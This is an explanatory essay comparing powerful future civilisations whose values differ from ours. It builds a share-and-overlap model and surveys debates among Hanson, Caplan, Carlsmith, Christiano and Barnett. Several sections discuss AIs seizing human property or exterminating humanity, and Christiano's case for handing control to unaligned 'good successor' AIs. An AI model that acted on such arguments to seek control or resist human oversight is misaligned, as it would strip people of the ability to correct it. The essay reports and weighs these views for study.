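# Capability versus faithful values: would a more powerful civilisation with different values still preserve what we care about?

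## The question and a simple model of the trade-off

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how to value a future civilisation that is far more powerful than today's but wants different things. The problem arises because a new technology can multiply what a civilisation is able to produce and also change what it tries to produce. Much of the recent writing treats advanced artificial intelligence as the likely cause of both changes, but the same question would arise if our human descendants' values drifted from ours over many generations.

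Suppose someone today could choose between two futures. In one, a civilisation with about the resources of the present world keeps present-day values intact and uses everything it has to serve them. In the other, civilisation becomes a thousand times as productive, but only a hundredth of its resources go to anything the chooser would think worthwhile. The rest go to projects the chooser would consider neither good nor bad. The second future contains ten times as much of what the chooser cares about, but by the chooser's standards it also wastes nearly all of its potential. Both facts are correct, and people tend to reach opposite verdicts depending on which one they focus on.

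*Value fidelity* is how closely the aims of a future civilisation match the values of the person comparing the futures, whom we call the judge. This definition doesn't assume that the judge is right about ethics or that there are objective moral facts. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, that readers who doubt there are such facts can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection.

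### Share and overlap

A future can preserve something the judge cares about in two ways. The first is through a *share*, the fraction of the civilisation's resources that somebody uses exactly as the judge's values recommend. If an AI-run civilisation took the rest of the galaxy but left humans the solar system to run as they pleased, human values would have a small share. The second is through *overlap*, which occurs when resources used for somebody else's values also produce things the judge values, either because the two sets of values are similar or as a by-product. A civilisation in which nobody holds the judge's values but everybody leads a happy life full of friendship and discovery would give the judge no share but, most likely, a great deal of overlap.

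How much overlap there is depends on who is judging. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) imagines a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Someone who thinks that only conscious experience matters could find that future close to ideal, while someone who thinks that a good life also needs knowledge and friendship could find almost nothing of value in it. Overlap can also be negative. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling other star systems would be a moral catastrophe however it was organised.

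Many disputes about the future confuse share with overlap. An optimist may say that powerful AIs will leave humans enough to live comfortably, and a pessimist may reply that the AIs will use everything else for worthless things. The first claim is about share and the second is about overlap, so both may be right. The word "alignment" is ambiguous in a similar way. Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, distinguishes an AI that does what a person wants because the two are trading, as an employee works for a wage, from one that does so because it has the same values. In the first case the person gets a share, and presumably keeps it only while they have something to offer in return. In the second the overlap is complete, so it hardly matters who owns what.

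### The model

One line of bookkeeping holds both ideas:

V = R[s + (1 − s)q]

V is the value of the future to the judge. R is the amount of resources, measured in units such that the modest civilisation has 1. The share s runs from 0 to 1. The overlap q is the average worth to the judge of a unit of resources outside that share, on a scale where a unit used exactly as the judge would wish is worth 1. If q is 1, other people's projects are as good as the judge's own. If q is 0, they are worthless, and if it is negative, they do harm.

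The modest civilisation has R = 1 and s = 1, so V is 1. The productive civilisation in the opening choice has R = 1,000, s = 0.01 and q = 0, so V is 10. With q at zero, the two futures have equal value when 1,000 × s = 1, so the break-even share is 0.1%. For any R, the break-even share is 1/R, so doubling capacity halves it.

Now let the rest of the civilisation's activity be slightly bad instead of neutral, with q = −0.02. The bracket becomes 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.02, or −0.0098, and V is about −9.8. A future that was ten times as good as the modest one is now worse than an empty universe. The sign flips because q applies to 99% of the resources and the share is only 1% of them, so any overlap below roughly −1% outweighs the share. Anyone who argues that a small share is enough must therefore also assume that the rest of the resources are used in a way that is at worst about neutral. Likewise,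 an overlap of +1% with no share is worth as much as the 1% share.

| Future | R | s | q | V (linear) | V/(1 + V) (bounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, faithful | 1 | 100% | – | 1 | 0.50 |
| Thousandfold, break-even share | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Thousandfold, small share | 1,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Thousandfold, no share, slight overlap | 1,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Thousandfold, small share, slight harm | 1,000 | 1% | −0.02 | −9.8 | – |
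| Thousandfold, faithful | 1,000 | 100% | – | 1,000 | 0.999 |

Two of the simplifications matter. First, the model gives the modest civilisation a perfect score for fidelity, which is generous if that civilisation is meant to resemble today's world. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the present world falls far short on most moral views, and that the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals a year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. If today's civilisation gets only a tenth of the possible value out of its resources, the break-even share drops from 0.1% to 0.01%. Second, the formula adds up the value of each parcel of resources as if it didn't depend on the others. It therefore cannot represent the views of someone who objects to inequality between regions or wants variety across the whole.

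### Linear and bounded values

The model so far has assumed *linear* values, on which doubling the resources, equally well used, doubles the value. On *bounded* values, added resources matter less and less, and the total never passes a ceiling. A simple bounded function is x/(1 + x), where x is the total from the formula. The modest civilisation then scores 0.5, the thousandfold civilisation with a 1% share scores 10/11, and a thousandfold civilisation wholly devoted to the judge's values scores 1,000/1,001. The 1% share therefore achieves about 91% of the value of whole devotion, compared with 1% on linear values.

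The 91% depends heavily on how quickly the curve levels off. The function x/(1 + x) reaches half its maximum with the resources of a single modest civilisation. If reaching half took a thousand times as much, the 1% share would be worth only 2% of the best outcome, close to the 1% it would be worth on linear values. The function also gives nonsense for totals below −1, so a judge with bounded values needs another rule for harms. Which moral views are linear and which are bounded is a separate dispute.

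Bounded values make a small share look better, but they also make gambles look worse. Suppose the thousandfold civilisation brings only a one-in-ten chance of the 1% share, and otherwise nothing of worth. On linear values the expected total is 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as for the modest civilisation. On the bounded function it is about 0.09, compared with a certain 0.5 for the modest civilisation. Someone with these bounded values would accept the change if the share were guaranteed, but refuse it at one-in-ten odds.

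### Compared with what?

The verdict also depends on the alternative. The 1% share is worth 10, which is ten times the value of today's world continued, if we generously count today's world as the modest civilisation. It is also a gain of 10 over extinction. But a fully faithful thousandfold civilisation would be worth 1,000, so the 1% share is 99% less than what was possible. None of these baselines is correct in general. The first two are more useful for deciding whether to allow a technology at all, and the third is more useful to someone who expects the technology to arrive anyway and hopes to steer it.

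Using extinction as a baseline needs particular care when AI is the cause. Matthew Barnett observes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that AIs that displaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the alternative to a human future would be an AI future rather than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "extinction" only for the case in which humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them, and they assign that case a value of 0.

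The *best feasible future* is at the other end of the scale, with a value of 1. It is the 99.99th percentile outcome on a well-informed estimate of how well things could go. Humanity could reach it, but only with extraordinary luck and effort. A *mostly-great future* has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

"Half the value" needs explaining, since we can't measure the goodness of a civilisation directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow a method from decision theory. The judge compares getting some future F for certain with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of F is the p at which the judge considers the two equally good. A mostly-great future is therefore one that the judge considers at least as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. The method works for any judge who can rank all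 such prospects and whose rankings satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. It doesn't settle what anyone should do, because a person might rank the gamble higher and still think it very wrong to take that risk on other people's behalf.

Linear and bounded values give very different results when the method is applied to the model, with the faithful thousandfold civilisation as the best feasible future. A judge with linear values would consider a certainty of the modest civilisation just as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of the thousandfold one, with extinction otherwise. A judge who used x/(1 + x) would need that chance to be about one in two. Many people find the linear judge's attitude fanatical, and that reaction is a large part of the case for treating value as bounded.

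Moorhouse and MacAskill's *common-sense utopia* is the case that best tests intuitions. About a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This civilisation stays roughly within the solar system. In an illustrative table, they give this future a value of 0.8 on bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. MacAskill suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures. This sounds absurd to most people at first, and it depends almost entirely on how much room there is beyond the solar system.

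### How large the gains could be

A thousandfold increase in capacity is small compared with what physics allows. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated how much power a civilisation would have if it captured all the light available at successively larger scales. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts. A thousand times that is only about 6% of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

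| Scale | Power in watts | Multiple of humanity's power today |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 17,000 |
| Output of the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| Output of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | about 3 × 10³³ |

The affectable universe is Ord's name for everything that an influence leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. It is finite because the expansion of space is accelerating, which carries distant galaxies away faster than anything sent after them can catch up. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years. Ord calculates that it holds about 17.5 billion galaxies, a figure he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Other work gives similar limits. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*,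 estimated that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at the same redshift as Ord does, about 1.8. (Redshift is the stretching of light from receding galaxies, which astronomers use as a measure of distance.)

These figures are upper limits, and a real civilisation might fall far short of them. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter. The figures also assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating indefinitely. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, so delay reduces what a civilisation could reach, though only by a tiny proportion.

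Growth makes it easier to beat the present but no easier to come close to the best feasible future. If R could reach 3 × 10³³, then on linear values with q at zero the break-even share against today's world would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁴, which is far less than a single star. But the judge still obtains only a fraction s of the best outcome, however large R becomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on linear values an ideal society spread across the entire Milky Way, with the other galaxies put to no especially good use, would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was feasible. A common-sense utopia around one star would achieve something like one part in 10²², so the 0.0001 in their table is best read as a stand-in for a far smaller number.

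### Four views

Writers fall roughly into four camps, which rely on different terms of the formula. The economist Robin Hanson, whose *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) replies to the third camp, expects values to change regardless and thinks a large enough gain in capacity, R, can make up for it. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, and Barnett think AI successors with different values could be good in their own right, so q may be well above zero, although Christiano denies that this would be true of every AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think a powerful civilisation with even slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing worth having, which puts both s and q close to zero. The fourth camp relies on division and trade. If people who hold the judge's values keep even a small s, they may be able to do a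 great deal with it, partly through *moral trade*, in which each party thinks the exchange makes the world better by its own moral view.

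## The view that greater capacity makes up for changed values

Hanson (2016) starts by observing that human values have already changed a great deal, more than once. *The Age of Em*, a book about an imagined economy of machine minds, divides the human past into three eras. Foragers lived in small bands, shared large game and enforced norms against bragging and open dominance. Farmers, who began to replace them about 10,000 years ago, went to war, owned land and slaves, and conformed much more closely to religion and custom. Industrial people have moved back towards some forager attitudes, such as tolerance and a liking for leisure, but they accept more ranking and command at work than most farmers would have. Growth sped up with each change. Hanson writes in the book's *Introduction* that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 1,000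 years, while the output of the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years.

Where foragers and farmers lived as neighbours, the foragers often strongly criticised farming culture, and farmers later took much the same view of industry. Many in both groups must have been tempted to disown descendants who took up the new ways. Yet hardly anyone today thinks those descendants built a worthless world, and Hanson expects our successors to differ from us by about as much as we differ from farmers. He also thinks new habits come mostly from people adapting to new circumstances, and less from moral progress than we suppose, so we shouldn't expect to recognise the next set as improvements.

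Hanson compares people who reject such a future with parents who disown a child, in a passage quoted at length in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He says a parent whose child refuses to fight for the nation, or goes to work for a cigarette company, should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is a core value or just a revisable opinion. That means looking at the child's life in some detail. Hanson asks critics of the future to do the same, and to listen to what its inhabitants enjoy and what they would criticise about us. He tells critics who still want to disown those inhabitants afterwards, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

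History gives some support to this modest conclusion. People can dislike a way of life and still find a good deal of value in it. A forager who disapproved of cities could still recognise friendship, music and the love of children there. In the model's terms, the overlap q can stay above zero through a change as large as the one from foraging to industry, though this example doesn't establish how far above.

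### An economy of emulated minds

An *em*, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a model that processes signals in the same way, so the em would behave much like the original person. Hanson assumes this is feasible and works out the consequences using standard economics and other social science. Since anyone with spare hardware can copy an em, the supply of skilled labour becomes practically unlimited, and wages fall to little more than the cost of running an em. Employers want copies of only the best workers, so most ems descend from about a thousand people. The economy doubles roughly every month. Biological humans can no longer earn wages, but they own much of the assets the new economy grew from, and most live comfortably on their investments.

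By present standards, em lives are strange and in some ways grim. Ems work for half or more of their waking hours and can barely afford to exist. Most ems running at any moment are short-lived copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. But ems live in beautiful virtual worlds without intense hunger, illness or pain, they love their jobs, and they think of the end of a copy as something they won't remember rather than as a death. Hanson writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em."

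In the chapter *Choices*, Hanson acknowledges that whether the em world is good depends on the criterion. He cites a 2013 study in which people comparing possible futures cared mainly about how warm and moral the inhabitants would be, and hardly at all about population, pleasure or wealth. He thinks the em world does well on that test, and also on the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

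The utilitarian case is strong because the numbers are so large. Hanson expects billions of ems, perhaps trillions, with a typical em running at about a thousand times human speed. A trillion ems at that speed would live through 10¹⁵ subjective years in one calendar year. His figures for past births, including near-human ancestors, total between 120 and 220 billion. Even if all those people had lived to seventy, they would have lived at most about 1.5 × 10¹³ years in total. One calendar year with a trillion ems would therefore contain more than sixty times as much experience as all of history so far. Even if a subjective em year were worth only a tenth of a human year, that calendar year would still be worth more than six times all of history.

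But this calculation also assumes some overlap in values, because it works only for someone who sees worth in lives that beings with different values are glad to live. Someone who cares about variety may not count a million copies of one workaholic as a million lives. And if em lives were bad, greater capacity would increase the harm.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, thinks the lives of ems could well be bad. He asks why their creators wouldn't use pain and the threat of death if these would get more work out of them. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody motivates by torture. Caplan, in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, answered that research on motivation concerns workers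 who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, produced a bomb quickly under threat of execution. Caplan is right about the limits of that research, and nobody has studied workers whose owners can copy, reset and delete them, but one weapons programme is weak evidence for a whole economy.

### The exchange over human extinction

Caplan also objected that Hanson cared too little about what happened to biological humans. In June 2016, on the economics site Econlib, he asked Hanson to rate, from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise), the Earth as it is, the age of em as the book describes it, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. He gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they died out naturally, a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further, and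 a 4.9 to the same future with biological humans extinct a year later.

Caplan was appalled, and wrote that if robots did wipe out mankind, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knows, and couldn't understand why Hanson didn't feel the need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future. Hanson rejected the charge of indifference in a comment on Econlib, writing that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 "is a HUGE harm if the total value of the future universe is huge".

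The reply is consistent. If each point on the scale stood for a trillion good lives, the 0.1 points lost to extinction would stand for a hundred billion, more than ten times the number of people now alive. But the em transition adds 3 points, thirty times that loss. On these scores, an em future in which every biological human soon dies is far better than one in which humans live on without AI. Caplan (2016) later reported that Hanson, in a public debate, had put the chance that ems exterminate mankind within a year at 30%. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. If the 5 describes a future in which humans survive, a 30% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 0.03 points, a hundredth of the gain.

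So Hanson's scores put losses to present humans on the same scale as gains to beings who don't exist yet, with no visible extra weight for present humans. Many moral views would add such a weight, or would forbid anyone to impose these losses however large the gains. The scores are compatible with such a ban, since they rank outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. Hanson also stressed that his book presented him as an expert on facts, not values. Much of the 5 may come from whatever follows the em era, so it doesn't measure em life alone.

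The two economists also disagree about a factual question, whether robots can be conscious. Caplan doesn't think they can, according to Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. If Caplan is right, em lives have no value of their own, however many there are. His remark about an infinite population is therefore weak evidence of how he would weigh present people against future people who did have experiences. Hanson finds it bizarre to make moral worth depend on which atoms a mind is made of.

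### Fear of strangers and the case for law

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that much of the alarm about AI is really alarm about the future. He assumes that human culture is very malleable, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the past 100,000 years, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions are right, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours even if nobody builds AI, and some of us may live to meet them as more powerful neighbours. He says the familiar scenario in which an AI suddenly improves itself and kills everyone differs from this in what the successors are made of, in the speed of the change, and in the lower odds that a single AI would preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears*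 (2023), he attributes people's willingness to treat AIs as alien partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

Differences over property rights deserve more weight than Hanson gives them, since many people who fear AI fear that it will take what they have and kill them. His answer, in *Prefer Law to Values*, is to rely on law. He imagines someone who has to leave their country and choose another. They would look for people they knew and liked, low prices, and safety from theft and violence, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. While robots are about as capable as humans, he argues, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding partners. Once they are vastly more capable, he thinks we will be more like retirees choosing where to settle. We will have little to sell and will mostly need neighbours who respect our property. If the robots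 keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects us, our "retirement income" could support a comfortable life at the edge of a very rich civilisation.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why the strong would keep to such an arrangement. The rest of society could already band together to kill and rob the retired, but this would be hard to organise, and every conspirator would have to wonder which group came next. A group with friends and business partners throughout society is also harder to attack, because it hears of the plan early and others suffer if it disappears. Hanson therefore wants robots to live and trade among humans instead of in separate enclaves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he adds that shared tastes can even make conflict worse, since someone who loves sea views is better off when their rich neighbours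 prefer mountains.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a forum post, argues that law protects the weak only while those who hold most of the power in society stay committed to enforcing it. That commitment may survive the arrival of robots if it comes from the way institutions work, but perhaps not if it depends on human traits such as empathy or conformism. Caplan objects that ems live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance per em generation that they seize human property adds up to about 40% per human year, if a hundred generations fit into that year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

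Even a law that held forever would protect only what humans own. It would secure the share s but leave the overlap q to chance. That may satisfy someone planning their own retirement, but not someone who wants the rest of the universe to contain something worthwhile. Hanson calls concerns of this kind "meddling preferences" and expects peace and productivity to matter more. They probably do matter more to someone choosing a country, but the value of a whole future depends mostly on what everyone else does with their resources. Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* suggests a partial remedy, in which older generations sign contracts to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He considers this safer and more workable than trying to prove that AIs will always keep benign values.

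### Whether the past is a fair test

We approve of the changes that produced us, but we judge them by the values those changes gave us. In a 2024 essay on Hanson's critique, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that practically anyone is glad that the process which created them didn't aim at different values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. Our relief that the ancient Greeks failed to keep us Greek is therefore weak evidence that the change was good. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad after full reflection, and in some cases they might be. If the argument against slavery could have persuaded Aristotle, then abolition served his own deeper values. But this defence works only if reason drove the change, and Hanson denies that it mostly did.

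The losers of past transitions are also not here to judge the results. By Hanson's own account, all but one subspecies of proto-human went extinct when humans emerged, and the Neanderthals contributed only a few percent of our DNA. He thinks the later transitions shared their gains more widely, but that the em transition would reverse this trend.

Past changes of culture also left human biology largely as it was. Hanson explains the industrial return to forager attitudes by saying that people evolved to find forager behaviour natural, and that wealth weakened the pressures that had made them live like farmers. If he is right, ten thousand years of farming did not remove the older dispositions. Caplan, who finds Shakespeare's characters and Roman historians perfectly intelligible, sees a largely constant human nature. Hanson replied that the extent of past change was a tiny point in his book,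 but it matters a great deal to the argument from past eras, because a shared nature may be why people of one era can find anything worthwhile in the next.

Ems would keep most of human nature because they copy human brains, but other AIs might not. Hanson expected ems to arrive while the rest of AI was less than halfway to human-level ability. Instead, engineers have built highly capable language models, and nobody has emulated a human brain. The analogy with past eras is therefore weaker for the AI that exists than for the ems in his book.

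Hanson can answer that AIs will be more like us than critics expect, and that future humans will be less like us. Carlsmith addresses both claims. Hanson supports the first by arguing that AIs will have to fit into roles designed for people, and that legal and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI could do a human job without having human values, and because the incentives may fail once AIs hold most of the hard power. A commenter on the essay defended Hanson differently, arguing that AIs may not unite against humans, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. Another replied that the outcome for us could be much the same either way, unless many of the AIs are reliably aligned.

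Carlsmith finds the claim about future humans more interesting. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified our ancestors would be on reflection, but he grants for the sake of argument that even without AI, values would drift until our descendants built a world that was worthless to us. Anyone who wants the future to have value would then have a reason to influence human values as well, whereas Hanson recommends tolerance. Carlsmith adds that this need not mean freezing today's opinions, and that it isn't brainwashing, because it affects which people come to exist and doesn't alter anyone who already does. He still feels uneasy about one generation choosing the values of all the others, and thinks Hanson is right to press the point. But if ordinary human change would also lose most of what we care about, AI is less of a special case, and the loss is still as large.

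### Cultural drift

More recently, Hanson himself has become alarmed about changing values. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* is another writer's reconstruction of a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson holds that competition between species does more for adaptation than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. Over the past few centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and war and famine, which used to eliminate cultures that worked badly, have declined. Norms still change quickly, but selection does much less to remove the harmful changes. In a post excerpted in Lifeboat's *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), he writes that these changes are "not mostly driven by reason". In *Our Big Oops*, he warns that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to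 have an adaptive culture.

Part of this worry already appeared in *The Age of Em*, which described the present as a "dreamtime" of unusually maladaptive behaviour, with low fertility in rich countries as the clearest sign. It can also be reconciled with Hanson's earlier tolerance, because he was willing to accept strange successors if they flourished, and he now fears that they will dwindle. In the model, this kind of drift threatens R, the amount of resources, more than it threatens fidelity.

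Even so, the two positions are hard to reconcile. He used to present change that owed little to reason as the normal course of history, which we should study before condemning. He now treats it as a danger, because he thinks selection no longer keeps it in check. But selection favours whatever persists, and he concedes in *The Age of Em* that adaptive behaviour may be bad for the world as a whole. Descendants who valued nothing except reproduction could be perfectly adaptive. Adaptiveness helps determine whether we will have descendants, but someone still has to judge whether their lives are worth having.

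Hanson has also come close to disowning his own culture. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his essay *Betrayed by Culture*, in which he calls his culture broken and says he can no longer stay loyal to it, including its key norms. He reached this view after long study, which is what he advises parents to do before disowning a child. A reader who finishes *The Age of Em* and still rejects the em world has followed the same advice.

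## The view that successors with other values can be good in their own right

Hanson's case for the em world depends on the ems sharing some of our values. Paul Christiano considered a harder version of the problem in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He asked whether we could still be glad if an AI trained from scratch, rather than copied from a human brain, spread through the universe and got what it wanted.

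He leaves aside what would happen to people on Earth and asks about all the other stars and galaxies. In the model's terms, he asks how high the overlap q would be if the share s were close to zero. If forced to guess, he would say that the good an unaligned AI did by pursuing its own values would recover about 25% of the expected value we lose by building it. He adds that more thought could lower this figure to zero or raise it above 90%.

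Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An unaligned AI can therefore still want good things for its own reasons. One commenter objected that any successor we approve of must share our values at some level, and so must be aligned. This objection is mostly about the word "aligned", because an AI can share someone's values without trying to do what they want, and Christiano is asking how often that would happen.

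### Moral patients and good successors

The most useful part of the essay is its easily missed distinction between moral patients and good successors. A *moral patient* is a being whose welfare counts for its own sake. A *good successor* is a being to whom we should be glad to hand the future. A pig is a moral patient but would not be a good successor. Similarly, an AI could suffer terribly whenever someone thwarted it and still want nothing except paperclips. We would owe it decent treatment, but we would be foolish to hand it the future. A machine with no feelings could be a good successor without being a moral patient, since it might fill the galaxy with flourishing people.

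Christiano worries that compassionate people will argue for the welfare of AIs and, without noticing, also argue that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. He thinks this mistake comes partly from comparing AIs with children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange descendant of profit, though he thinks neither comparison is good. He also warns that developers may soon be able to optimise AIs to win sympathy. If an automated PepsiCo seemed more human than humans do, anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He accepts that the opposite error is a real risk too, since humans can be terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy.

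The two questions are separate, but the answers can conflict in practice. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. Sensible precautions with a machine, such as confining it, watching everything it does and retraining it when it disobeys, would be serious wrongs if done to a person.

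Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. The 10% is part of the definition, not a forecast of how dangerous AI is. His 25% is an average over the unaligned AIs we might build. It could mean that about a quarter of them would be good successors and the rest worthless, or that all of them would be mediocre.

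### The golden rule and the simulated civilisations

Christiano's case that at least some unaligned AIs are good successors starts from the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, even though they can offer him little in return, largely because he would want them to help him if their positions were swapped. For similar reasons, he would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri. He suggests that our relation to an unaligned AI might be much like our relation to aliens, except that we got here first and so have all the power. If we use that power to insist on an aligned AI, we may run a significant risk of extinction or of building something nobody would want, and a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand over to the aliens instead.

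He would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilisations as we do, so that it was pure luck which of us arrived first. A real AI wouldn't, so he imagines a way to create such an AI. Its builders simulate an Earth-like planet and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, the builders show it the real world and give it control. Its members run on computers, so they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do and would survive any ecological disaster. They would also find it easier to align AIs of their own, since those AIs wouldn't have as large a speed advantage over them.

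If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its home and get a new one inside another civilisation's simulation. Christiano calls the result an interstellar shuffle and thinks it would be much better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

Without a test, selfish civilisations would accept a new home without giving up the old one, so the policy would transfer resources from the nice to the mean. The simulators can prevent this by releasing a civilisation only if it would itself hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. The nice civilisations then trade places with one another, and the mean ones face the risk of extinction without this help. If one civilisation in ten passes, the simulators need about ten attempts. Christiano thinks each attempt would need less computation if they simulated only the people and decisions that matter,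 and that someone could predict what the modern world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people.

One reason for those outside a simulation to be so generous is that a policy of generosity is better for everyone who might adopt it, including us. Christiano thinks that even a person who cares only about the consequences of their own act has a reason to be generous, because we can't tell whether we are outside, deciding whether to release a simulated civilisation, or inside, being tested for kindness. Kindness may require a large sacrifice if we are outside, but it is how we get released if we are inside. This argument depends on the testers being able to judge intentions accurately, and it fails if a civilisation can act kindly during the test and defect afterwards.

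A commenter pointed out that a civilisation that would hand over control to anyone is a bad recipient, because giving it control amounts to giving control to whichever civilisation it picks. So the testers have to find out whether the simulated civilisation would test its own candidates properly, and whether those candidates would do the same. They have to predict this without running every later simulation in full, since a simulated world can't contain more computing than the world that runs it. The commenter thought predicting an alien society this well might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

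Christiano says the scheme is hideously impractical and completely insane. It is meant only to show that good successors are possible, and it makes a reasonable case for that. Anyone who rejects the argument must either deny that the golden rule extends that far or find something about a simulated history that makes its people worth much less than us. Christiano doubts that such details matter much. For example, he wouldn't expect life on the simulated planets to be less valuable if they were 10% smaller than real ones.

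Extending the argument from these simulated people to the AIs that companies build is much harder. Engineers trained today's language models to predict human text and then to give answers that people approve of, which is a bigger difference than a difference in planet size. Soares, for one, expects much more of evolved aliens than of misaligned AI.

The argument also depends partly on an indirect benefit that the formula for V leaves out. Another commenter distinguished successors that do good with our part of the universe from successors that are good for us indirectly, because our willingness to hand over is correlated with other civilisations' willingness to hand over to beings like us. Christiano was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind. Someone who doubts that this correlation benefits us can still appeal to the plain golden rule, but has less use for the elaborate tests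 and trades.

Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. If an aligned AI keeps humans in control, they can think for as long as they like and still hand over to some other kind of mind later, whereas a handover can't be undone. He therefore treats good successors as a plausible Plan B in case alignment proves too difficult. In 2018, very little work had gone into identifying which AIs would be good successors, and his best guess was that this was the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

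### Barnett's argument for rough parity

The case for keeping options open depends on the people in control using them well, and Barnett doubts they would. He accepts that successors could be good, and asks whether aligned AI would be any better.

Barnett's 2024 essay on the moral value of unaligned AIs starts from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AIs with preferences unlike ours satisfied them and enjoyed doing so, a total utilitarian would count that as much as the same satisfaction in humans. Aligned AI would be better only if it led to more wellbeing, and Barnett considers two reasons it might. Aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other conscious beings.

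Barnett finds little to support the first. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it probably isn't a rare accident. Leading theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a machine could copy, and none of them requires the machine to share our goals. Even AIs devoted to paperclips could take conscious satisfaction in making them. He doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury wristwatch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip.

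Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with Barnett in its comments, suggested that pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve a problem that octopuses and humans share, which is having to learn and act with the same brain at the same time. AIs may not have this problem. In the usual AI training, a separate process adjusts the system after it has acted, and the system never receives the reward as something it could feel. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at about 20%, and called the number very made-up. This weakens the inference from animals to AIs, but it applies equally to aligned and unaligned AIs, so it can lower the value of a future full of AI minds without making the unaligned ones worse than the aligned ones.

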